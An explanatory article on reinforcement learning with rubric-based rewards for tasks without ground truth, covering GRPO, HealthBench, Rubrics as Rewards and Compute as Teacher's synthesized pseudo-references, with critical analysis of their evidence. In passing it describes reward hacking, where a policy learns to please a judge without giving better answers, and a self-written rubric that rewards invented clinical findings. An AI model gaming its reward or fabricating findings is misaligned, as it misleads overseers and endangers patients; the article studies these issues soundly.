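# Reinforcement learning from self-generated rubrics in domains without ground truth

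## Training a model when no program can check its answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a short program can do the scoring. Much of what people ask a language model, though, calls for answers that no program can score, such as a reply to a worried parent. For these questions, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of specific statements that a good answer should satisfy. A second model checks each answer against the list. Human experts can write a rubric, or it can be drawn from an answer already known to be good. The model in training can also write the rubric without human help, but it is less obvious that this should work, because the model then sets the standard for its own score.

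### Rollouts, rewards and the group average

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Each complete answer is a *rollout*. A *reward* is a number that scores a rollout, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

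A bare number means little, though. A reward of 0.6 could be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used older method, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Here the policy writes a group of rollouts for the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The algorithm subtracts that average from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

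advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of each token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 1, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, each group held 64 rollouts, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

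The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of other rollouts from the same prompt. Because the calculation divides by the group's standard deviation, a group split evenly between scores of 7 and 8 produces the same advantages as one split evenly between 1 and 10. A trivial difference in reward can therefore change the policy as much as a large one, so it matters a good deal what the small differences reflect.

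For a maths problem, a program can compute the reward by finding the final answer in the rollout and comparing it with the expected one. It returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain string match on the model's boxed expression. Two rollouts that reach the same answer by different routes get the same reward, however well either is written. Code allows a similar check, because a program can run unit tests. Domains where a program can check the answer are called *verifiable*.

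A patient who asks how to manage mildly raised blood pressure could get several good replies. One might open with diet and exercise, another might first ask which medicines the patient already takes, and a third might explain when to see a doctor and leave the rest for that visit. A program has no single correct answer to check these replies against, and competent doctors could disagree about which is best. A reply can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit something important. The same problems arise in free-form conversation and creative writing. These domains are *non-verifiable*, and reinforcement learning in them needs a different source of reward.

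### From one overall score to separate criteria

The established source of reward is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against that model. This takes tens of thousands of comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, or on the quirks of the labellers.

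A cheaper option is to have another language model, the *judge*, rate each answer, commonly from 1 to 10. In the simplest version, the judge is told only that 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent. Jayalath and colleagues describe the faults of this method as well documented: the ratings are inconsistent across prompts, favour long or fluent answers, and are open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to raise its score without giving better answers. They cite earlier work for these faults and do not measure them separately. GRPO does not correct for these faults. If two rollouts are equally sound and the judge gives the longer one an 8 and the shorter one a 7, the policy learns to write longer answers.

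Rubrics are meant to give the judge easier questions. The word comes from education, where a rubric spells out what a marker should look for. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of evaluation, which are an overall verdict, scores on several dimensions, and "atomic" criteria. An atomic criterion is a minimal statement that an answer either satisfies or does not, so the judge no longer has to decide how well the answer satisfies it.

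Jayalath and colleagues expect several benefits from replacing a single overall score with a list of criteria. A judge should answer "does this response recommend seeing a professional?" more consistently than "is this response good?". Researchers can see which criteria a rollout failed, which a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show. And an answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends lifestyle changes" whatever its length or phrasing, so style should count for less. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't show that the benefits occur. It also assumes that the list contains the right criteria, since a judge that consistently applies bad ones will still reward bad answers.

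### Constitutional AI

Having a model apply written standards predates the recent work on rubrics. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described how to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, which they called the "constitution". A model answered provocative requests, criticised its own answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a preference model, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

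Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. The process still relied on human judgment, because people wrote the principles (in a fairly ad hoc way, as Bai and colleagues admit) and supplied the labels for helpfulness.

That last choice points to the limit of a constitution here. The principle "choose the less harmful answer" applies to nearly any conversation, but what makes an answer helpful depends on the question. A reply about a blood disorder needs different content from a reply about a sprained ankle. A handful of general principles can't specify that content, so each prompt needs its own criteria, and a person or a model has to write them for thousands of prompts.

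### HealthBench and criteria written by physicians

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the largest such effort in medicine and has become the main test bed for training with rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from a member of the public or a clinician, and the model under test has to write the next reply. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed the 48,562 rubric criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median conversation has 11 criteria.

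Physicians wrote the criteria, but the conversations are mostly artificial. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by the trade outlet HLTH (2025), that they came from "synthetic generation and human adversarial testing". In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to draw out bad answers. Liu and Liu warn that such conversations may lack the odd phrasing, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients. They also found that 85% of the conversations are in English.

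Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one loses 8. In the large subset the paper used, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction following.

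To compute a score, a judge model (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own set-up) decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, penalties included, divided by the sum of the positive points on offer. One of the cases in Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, shows how severe this can be. A clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

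| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific dosing for factor replacement | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25. Ravichandran and colleagues clip negative results to zero, so the answer would score 0 despite its correct advice on fluids. In other cases, the score can be higher than a doctor might give. Zheng and colleagues note that points add up with no minimum an answer must reach, so plenty of detail in one place can make up for a serious omission in another.

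When several physicians checked the same answer against the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The judge model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results in September 2026 on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, and the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

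HealthBench gives researchers an external standard for judging training methods. They can train a policy with any rewards and then test it on held-out conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Expert rubrics are much less practical as a source of training rewards, mainly because of the time and money they take to produce. Zheng and colleagues, who built a Chinese counterpart with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, report that a physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case and that an independent review took another 2 to 4 hours. They estimate that constructing the data cost around 1.6 million yuan.

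### Rubrics as Rewards: criteria from a known good answer

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI posted *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a strong language model wrote the rubrics instead of physicians. For each of about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, GPT-4o or o3-mini read the question and a reference answer, then wrote a rubric that labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

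One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents and then recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric makes the formula and the figure of 150 essential, and adds a criterion for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Nearly all the medical substance in that rubric comes from the reference answer, so if the reference had given the wrong dose, the rubric would have rewarded it.

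Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

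The implicit version performed best. It beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, and a policy can become good at satisfying one particular judge. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the score depends on choosing the correct option. A fixed list of four generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question, which is consistent with the objection to a short constitution.

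Somewhat oddly, the winning method still ends in a single overall score. The experiment is good evidence that a judge does better when given specific criteria, but weaker evidence that counting separate yes-or-no verdicts is the best way to use those criteria.

A second experiment compared sources of rubrics directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using the implicit version for all three kinds of rubric, and tested on 1,000 others:

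| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics the model wrote using a reference answer did as well as the physicians' rubrics, even though the physicians had also written the test. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, the score fell by 3.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial and that purely synthetic rubrics are not good enough for high-stakes fields.

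More encouragingly, the same table shows that a rubric written by a model without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points over the plain rating, matching a judge that could see the reference answer. The 0.3-point gap between them is probably meaningless, though the paper calls the rubric significantly better. The model writing the rubric didn't have to be powerful, either. When Gunjal and colleagues varied that model and withheld the reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the policy, led to 31.9%.

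### Criteria from the model's own rollouts

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath and colleagues, first posted September 2025) needs neither a reference answer nor a stronger model to write the rubric. A frozen copy of the policy merges several rollouts into one provisional answer and derives yes-or-no criteria from it. Each rollout's reward is the share of those criteria that a judge finds it meets.

A rubric written by a physician or built from a good reference answer can require a fact that the policy has never produced, such as the 150 milliequivalents in the bicarbonate case. A rubric built from rollouts is limited to the policy's own attempts and whatever its frozen copy can work out from them. If most of the attempts give the wrong dose, the criteria may well require the wrong dose. The policy can learn from this method only if the merged answer is better than the typical rollout that went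 into it.

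## Combining several answers into one pseudo-reference

Compute as Teacher builds its *pseudo-reference*, a provisional answer denoted s, from eight rollouts. Any procedure that turns the rollouts into s is an *aggregator*. Most aggregators pick one of the eight. Jayalath and colleagues instead have a model read all eight and write a new answer. They call this method *synthesis* and compare it with four methods that pick a rollout. Training requires no extra rollouts, because GRPO already samples a group for every question.

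### Majority voting

The simplest aggregator uses a program to extract the final answer from each rollout and picks the most frequent one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based a training method on this in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The policy writes 64 rollouts for a maths problem, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional answer. Training then treats that answer as correct and scores 32 of the rollouts 1 or 0 against it. Nobody supplies a correct answer during training, although the policy does practise on the same problems that are later used to test it.

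Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 mathematics questions of MATH-500. Its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

The AIME result is surprising because the vote was usually wrong. Early in training it was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the true answer would have produced. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the total. So when the vote settled on a wrong answer, most of the other wrong rollouts didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

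The 92% makes the rewards look somewhat better than they are, though. Suppose a sixth of a group matches a wrong provisional answer and no rollout is correct. Five-sixths of the rewards are then accurate, but GRPO gives the matching rollouts an advantage of about +2.24 and the others about −0.45, so training makes only the wrong provisional answer more likely. If this happens often enough, training can collapse.

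A well-known justification for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) restates for language models. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But rollouts from one model don't err independently. If a shared misconception produces most of them, sampling more makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

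Voting also discards every minority answer, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and sometimes the minority is right. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions at a time from a small Qwen model on AIME 2025. At least one was correct 61% of the time, but the vote was correct 46% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still described the field as lacking a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

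Voting doesn't work directly on free text. Eight replies about mildly raised blood pressure will be eight different strings with one vote each. A program could perhaps extract one conclusion from each reply, such as whether to see a doctor this week, and count those, but that would ignore nearly everything else a good reply contains.

### Picking one rollout without a vote

The other three ways of picking do work on free text.

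In *best-of-N by the model's own choice*, the model reads its N rollouts and picks the best. The quality of the pick is limited by the model's judgment, which varies widely between models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each of five judge models captures. GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% and Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6%. The models in Compute as Teacher have 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.3 70B, so there is little reason to expect them to choose well.

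*Lowest perplexity* uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | context, earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the rollout. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, so their perplexity is 4. The aggregator keeps the rollout with the lowest perplexity, which is the one whose tokens have the highest geometric mean probability under the model. Low perplexity is some evidence of confidence, but a bland reply in stock phrases can also score well.

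*Mutual predictability* measures how well the other rollouts predict a given one. Jayalath and colleagues put seven of the eight rollouts in a prompt in random order, add the remaining one at the end, and compute its perplexity. They repeat this with each rollout at the end and keep the one with the lowest perplexity.

The idea comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), where it was used for a rather different task. Wen and colleagues had a model label many separate questions, such as whether a claim is true or false, and searched for the set of labels in which each label was easiest to predict from all the others. Giving every question the same label would score well on this measure but be useless, so they added rules of logical consistency, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be true. The version for rollouts has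 no such rule, so eight replies that repeat the same bad advice can score well because each is easy to predict from the others.

None of these methods can return anything better than the best of the eight replies. If one reply has the right dose and another has the warning that should go with it, the method has to leave one of them out.

### Synthesis by a frozen copy

Synthesis can keep both. In the paper's notation:

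s ~ π₀( · | p_syn, o₁, …, o_G )

The o's are the rollouts, and G is the number of rollouts, here eight. p_syn is the written instructions, and π₀ is the *anchor*, a copy of the policy from before training. The symbol ~ means s is a sample, so a second run could produce a different s from the same rollouts.

For medical questions, Jayalath and colleagues instruct the anchor to find common themes, reconcile differences and preserve "all key insights" in an answer not much longer than the original replies. For mathematics, they instruct it to write a summary that states any contradictions and proposes a way to resolve them before writing its answer. They also tell it not to discard unique or contradictory points. The medical instructions don't include the separate summary step, so the anchor could satisfy much of them by pooling what the replies contain.

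*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a later paper on training with rubrics, interprets synthesis as implicit checking, because a model has to find where the rollouts disagree before it can settle the disagreement. Many models recognise errors more easily than they avoid them, and synthesis would benefit from that difference. This interpretation is plausible, but it assumes that the anchor actually looks for the disagreements.

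The anchor's weights stay fixed while the policy changes. Jayalath and colleagues give stability as the reason. The policy explores while the anchor estimates the best answer from the policy's rollouts, and they don't want changes in one to disturb the other. In TTRL, the provisional answer depends only on the current policy, so it drifts with the policy. A frozen anchor limits that drift but doesn't remove it, because the rollouts it receives still come from the changing policy. Freezing the anchor also means it never gets better than the untrained model at estimating answers from rollouts.

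The equation also has no term for the question, so the anchor receives only the eight answers. Jayalath and colleagues leave the question out so that the anchor can't ignore those answers and simply write a new one. In a preliminary test with Gemma 3 4B on MATH-500, adding the question raised accuracy by only 0.004.

That result is reassuring about accuracy but less so about whether the design serves its purpose. A solution to a maths problem usually restates the problem or sets up its equations in the first lines, so an anchor with eight solutions can probably reconstruct the question and solve it afresh anyway. Medical replies may leave out important details of the question. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a baby who is six weeks old, an age at which any fever needs urgent attention. If seven replies give general advice on fever and only one mentions the age, the anchor has to learn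 the most important fact in the case from a single sentence. The test on MATH-500 can't measure how often this happens.

### How the aggregators compare before any training

Jayalath and colleagues first tested the aggregators without updating any weights, so the policy and the anchor were the same model. On HealthBench, synthesis beat the best method of picking for all three models:

| Model | Synthesis | Best selection method | Difference |
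|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.37 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.32 | +0.03 |

These are relative gains of roughly 9% to 14%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat lower scores for synthesis, so the exact size of the gaps shouldn't carry much weight. The comparison is fairly demanding, since synthesis is measured against whichever selection method did best for each model.

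Results on mathematics were more mixed. With Qwen, synthesis scored 0.85 on MATH-500, compared with 0.81 for majority voting. With Llama, it did not improve on selection. More rollouts kept helping on MATH-500, but on HealthBench the benefit levelled off after about four. Jayalath and colleagues suggest that further useful omissions get harder to extract from free-form replies.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments help explain why results in mathematics vary. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, not trained for the task, to combine eight solutions, this time showing it the problem too. When the solutions came from a model that reasons at length before answering, the combined answers did worse than majority voting on two contests and beat it by about a point or less on the other two. When the solutions came from the same model with long reasoning switched off, the combined answers beat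 voting on all four contests, on one of them by 28.5% to 18.1%. Jayalath and colleagues also ran Qwen with long reasoning off. Synthesis may therefore add less for models that already check their own work. Zhao and colleagues got a consistent lead over voting in both settings only after training the aggregator on problems with known answers, which Compute as Teacher doesn't have.

### Does the anchor reconcile, or just try again?

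Synthesis gives the model an extra attempt at answering, which could raise the score even if the rollouts contributed nothing. Jayalath and colleagues tested this with Qwen on MATH-500 by giving the anchor one rollout instead of eight. If the extra attempt explained the gain, one rollout should do nearly as well, but accuracy was 0.80 with one and 0.85 with eight. The additional rollouts therefore help, and by more than voting can account for, since voting over eight reached only 0.81.

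This is good evidence that the anchor uses the rollouts it is given, but weaker evidence that it combines them. With eight rollouts, there is a better chance that at least one is correct, and an anchor that identified a correct minority answer and copied it would also beat the vote.

When synthesis and the majority gave different answers, synthesis was right 82–86% of the time, so the anchor doesn't just follow the majority. But this figure is hard to fit with the overall scores. Two different answers can't both be right, so voting was right on at most 18% of those questions, and synthesis should gain at least 64 questions on voting for every 100 disagreements. With Qwen, synthesis leads voting by 4 points, which means they can have disagreed on at most about 6% of the questions. The first version of the paper lists a disagreement rate of 14%, with no model specified. The figures may therefore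 come from different runs, which makes the overall scores safer to rely on.

On roughly 1% of MATH-500, or about five questions, all eight rollouts were wrong but the synthesized answer was right. No method that picks one of the rollouts could have answered these questions correctly.

Jayalath and colleagues work through one of them, from Gemma 3 4B. The problem defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i, applies F over and over, and asks for z₂₀₀₂. The first steps are:

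z₁ = (1/137 + 2i) / (1/137) = 1 + 274i

z₂ = (1 + 275i) / (1 + 273i)

z₃ = (−272 + 276i) / (274 + 274i) = 1/137 + i

The third step returns to the starting value, so the sequence repeats every three steps. Since 2002 = 3 × 667 + 1, the answer is z₁, or 1 + 274i.

The rollouts failed on the division in z₁. The second rollout set up the fraction correctly but left a stray 137 in the denominator, which gave (1 + 274i)/137. The sixth multiplied only the imaginary part by 137 and got 1/137 + 274i. The anchor identified the errors and gave 1 + 274i. Both attempts could have helped, since the second has the correct answer as its numerator and the sixth has the correct imaginary part with no stray denominator. Jayalath and colleagues argue that the model would have struggled to find the right method without seeing these attempts.

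Perhaps it would have, but a model that recovered the fraction from the second rollout could also have ignored everything after it and done the division again. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the model succeeds without reading any candidates, which the one-rollout test doesn't measure.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, ran this missing control on a closely related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 60 competition problems. In one condition the model read the problem and four candidate solutions, and in the other it got only the problem. Farmanfarmaian split the results by how many of the four candidates were correct:

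| Correct candidates | Model reads the candidates | Model solves afresh | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the model still recovered the correct answer 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without reading the candidates. Its wrong answers matched one of the displayed wrong answers 85–89% of the time, compared with 37–51% when it solved the problem fresh. Farmanfarmaian couldn't establish that copying caused the lower accuracy, and unrelated solutions to other problems lowered it too. So a handful of recoveries on MATH-500 isn't much evidence that the anchor combined the candidates into a correct answer.

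The results favor synthesis more in the middle row, where exactly one candidate was correct. Voting nearly always failed there, while the model that read the candidates got two-thirds right. Its lead over a fresh solve didn't pass the study's statistical test, but its lead over voting was very large. Picking out a lone correct solution, without any merging, could account for a good part of Qwen's lead over voting in Compute as Teacher.

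Farmanfarmaian also showed that the model can merge candidates when it has to. In a constructed task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model got 76.7% right with the candidates and none without them. It is unclear how often the model merges candidates on ordinary problems. The study covers one small model on hard problems, its candidates stop at their first answer, and its aggregator is given the problem, so the percentages don't transfer directly to Jayalath and colleagues' anchor.

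### Medical answers

All of this evidence about reconciliation comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For medical advice, the main evidence is the higher HealthBench score. But an anchor that only pooled the useful details from eight replies would also earn more points, even if it never resolved a disagreement.

Suppose five replies recommend one dose and three recommend another. The anchor might work out which is right, choose the majority's dose, mention both, or leave the dose out. Nobody has measured which it tends to do.

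The closest evidence on long free-text answers comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. They collected answers from three models to 100 research tasks, six of them medical, and had a fourth model merge the three answers to each task. They then used each task's own rubric to check which points the merged answers kept. Merging in a single call kept 97.4% of the desirable points that all three answers covered, 79.6% of those that two covered, and 43.7% of those that only one covered. The merged answers also scored about 1.4 points lower on average than the best of the three models did alone.

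Merging behaved rather like a soft vote, which helps when a point found in only one answer is wrong. But it also dropped more than half of the rubric-rewarded points that appeared in only one answer. The set-up differs from Compute as Teacher, where one small model produces all the rollouts and aggregates them. Rollouts from a single model are more likely to share mistakes, so agreement among them is a weaker sign of truth.

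Researchers could run the same count on HealthBench, recording for each criterion how many of the eight rollouts met it and whether the synthesised reply did. The criteria that subtract points for harmful content would be the most informative, because a merged reply can add enough detail to raise its total score while repeating a dangerous recommendation that most of the rollouts shared.

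## Writing yes-or-no criteria from the pseudo-reference

A judge could score the rollouts by comparing each one with the pseudo-reference. But two good replies to the same patient can differ in nearly every sentence, so "does this match?" is almost as vague a question as "is this good?". Jayalath and colleagues therefore have the anchor turn the pseudo-reference into a rubric first:

R ~ π₀( · | p_rub, s )

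R is the rubric, s is the pseudo-reference, and p_rub is a fixed set of written instructions. The anchor writes a new rubric each time a prompt comes up in training, and the judge applies it to all eight rollouts. The judge doesn't receive s, so a correct warning in s affects training only if the anchor turns it into a criterion.

### What the anchor has to write, and what it can't read

Jayalath and colleagues instruct the anchor to write at least five very specific criteria that a judge can check with a yes or a no. The criteria should cover accuracy, supporting evidence, logical structure and general quality, including tone and conciseness. They should be so demanding that hardly any answer gets a high rating.

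A criterion's difficulty matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts. Suppose all eight replies about raised blood pressure suggest exercise, but only two explain which symptoms need emergency care, and the merged reply contains both points. Every rollout meets a criterion about exercise, so that criterion changes none of the advantages. A criterion about emergency symptoms raises the reward of only two rollouts, so the policy learns to give that advice more often.

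The anchor can easily make a criterion hard to meet by packing several requirements into one sentence, or by requiring a minor detail that happens to appear in the merged reply. The instructions don't rule out either.

The anchor also doesn't receive the user's question, because its prompt contains only the instructions and the pseudo-reference. Synthesis leaves the question out too, and the judge's prompt contains only a criterion and a rollout. So once the policy has written its rollouts, no model involved in the reward receives the question. For example, Jayalath and colleagues illustrate their method with the criterion "Acknowledges the user's stated symptoms", which their judge can't properly check because it isn't given the user's description of those symptoms.

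The paper gives a reason for omitting the question from synthesis but none for omitting it here. Omitting it may help, because the anchor has to rely on the merged answer instead of a stock idea of what such questions need. But without the question, the anchor has no way to distinguish the parts of the answer the user wanted from the rest, or the facts the user supplied from those the policy made up.

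### Three rubrics for clinical documents

The paper prints three example rubrics that Qwen 3 4B wrote for HealthBench prompts. In one, a physician asks for the layout of a formal tuberculosis case report, with relevant lab tests and contact tracing. The rubric has five criteria, one for each part of the report:

| Part of the report | What the single criterion requires |
|---|---|
| Patient information | Name, date of birth, gender, address, occupation, phone number, primary care physician, facility |
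| Clinical history | Date of onset, complaints, duration, associated symptoms, exposure, previous tuberculosis, immigrant or refugee status, risk factors |
| Diagnostic tests | Sputum, imaging, blood and other tests, each with names, results and dates |
| Classification | Primary, extrapulmonary, latent and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and types of resistant strain |
| Contact tracing | Primary and secondary contacts, each with name, relationship, address, phone number, date of exposure and quarantine status |

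The criteria on diagnostic tests and contact tracing are substantive, because the physician asked for both and a case report without sputum results or exposure dates would be of little use. Much of the clinical history is substantive too, but the patient's primary care physician and the home address of every contact look more like details that happened to be in the merged answer.

The classification criterion is the weakest. Its categories overlap, since extrapulmonary disease can also be drug-resistant, and it has no separate entry for pulmonary tuberculosis, the most common form. A layout with separate fields for disease site and drug resistance would be clearer, but a strict judge could justifiably fail that layout under this criterion.

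In another example, a clinician supplies a short note about a new mother with mastitis, a breast infection, and asks the model to abbreviate it heavily for a handoff to the obstetrics team. The paper prints three criteria. One requires seven elements of the case, including the fever, the diagnosis and the ten-day course of antibiotics, which is a sound test of whether the shortened note omits anything important. Another rules out additional information such as lab results, which discourages the model from making up details. The third requires correct abbreviations and gives "F", "abx" and "re-eval" as examples.

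All three abbreviations were already in the clinician's note, so the model could return the note unchanged and meet all three criteria, even though the task was to shorten it. The anchor doesn't show that this was the task, because the request to abbreviate was in the question. A reply that shortened the note further by dropping the "F" after 101 might even lose credit.

The remaining example has a more serious fault. A clinician dictates findings for a 71-year-old man with a stroke and asks for a professional admission note. One criterion requires the note to record that he has had no chest pain, breathlessness, fainting, recent falls or head trauma, and another requires "no recent travel/exposure". The dictation mentions none of these. Presumably some rollouts invented the findings and the merged note kept them, or the anchor added them. Either way, the rubric rewards rollouts for making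 them up and penalises one that leaves the fields blank. Recent head trauma can affect which stroke treatments are safe, so recording its absence without evidence could do harm. An anchor with access to the dictation might detect the unsupported findings.

Jayalath and colleagues don't report how often criteria of this kind occur.

### Writing from the answer or from the question

To test whether the pseudo-reference improves the rubric, Jayalath and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with rubrics the anchor wrote from the pseudo-reference and once with rubrics it wrote from the question alone. The first model scored 0.38 on HealthBench and the second scored 0.34.

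The untrained model scored 0.29, so rubrics from the question alone produced slightly more than half of the improvement. The remaining 0.04 is fairly large compared with the standard error of 0.01 on each score. But those errors reflect variation between test questions, not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The paper reports this comparison for only one model.

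The gap is close to the 3.9 points that Gunjal and colleagues lost when they withheld reference answers from their rubric writer. The two experiments used different models, judges and test questions, so the similar figures could be a coincidence. It would be remarkable if an answer merged from Llama's own attempts helped a rubric writer as much as a known good answer.

When Jayalath and colleagues used the rollout with the lowest perplexity as the pseudo-reference, Llama scored 0.33, about the same as with no pseudo-reference. This suggests that synthesis improves a rubric because the merged answer is better than a typical rollout, not just because there is a complete answer to read.

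No experiment gives the anchor both the question and the pseudo-reference. This obvious test would take very little extra work and would show whether the faults in the mastitis and stroke rubrics go away.

### Giving the writer more to read

Three other methods from 2026 have a small model write its own rubrics, and all of them show the model the question when it writes them. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) and *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) both start from passages of existing text, and *SCOPE* also trains a model to set suitable tasks. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the model searches for evidence before writing the rubric.

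| Rubric writer in | Question | Complete answer | Competing answers | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayalath and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kwan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first two of these newer methods are forms of *self-play*, in which a model both invents and attempts the tasks. In Huang and colleagues' version, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage, such as part of a medical article, and writes a question with a reference answer. It then answers the question up to 32 times without seeing the passage. To write the rubric, the model reads the passage, the question, the reference answer and about ten of its attempts. Huang and colleagues instruct it to write at most five criteria that each distinguish better answers from worse ones.

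The reference answer is meant for cases where all the attempts are very similar. A criteria writer that saw only those attempts might base its criteria on a trivial difference between them. If it also sees a better answer, it should write criteria that all the attempts meet or fail together, and the question then drops out of the training data. The model grades its own attempts, and Huang and colleagues train it on the best and worst of them with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

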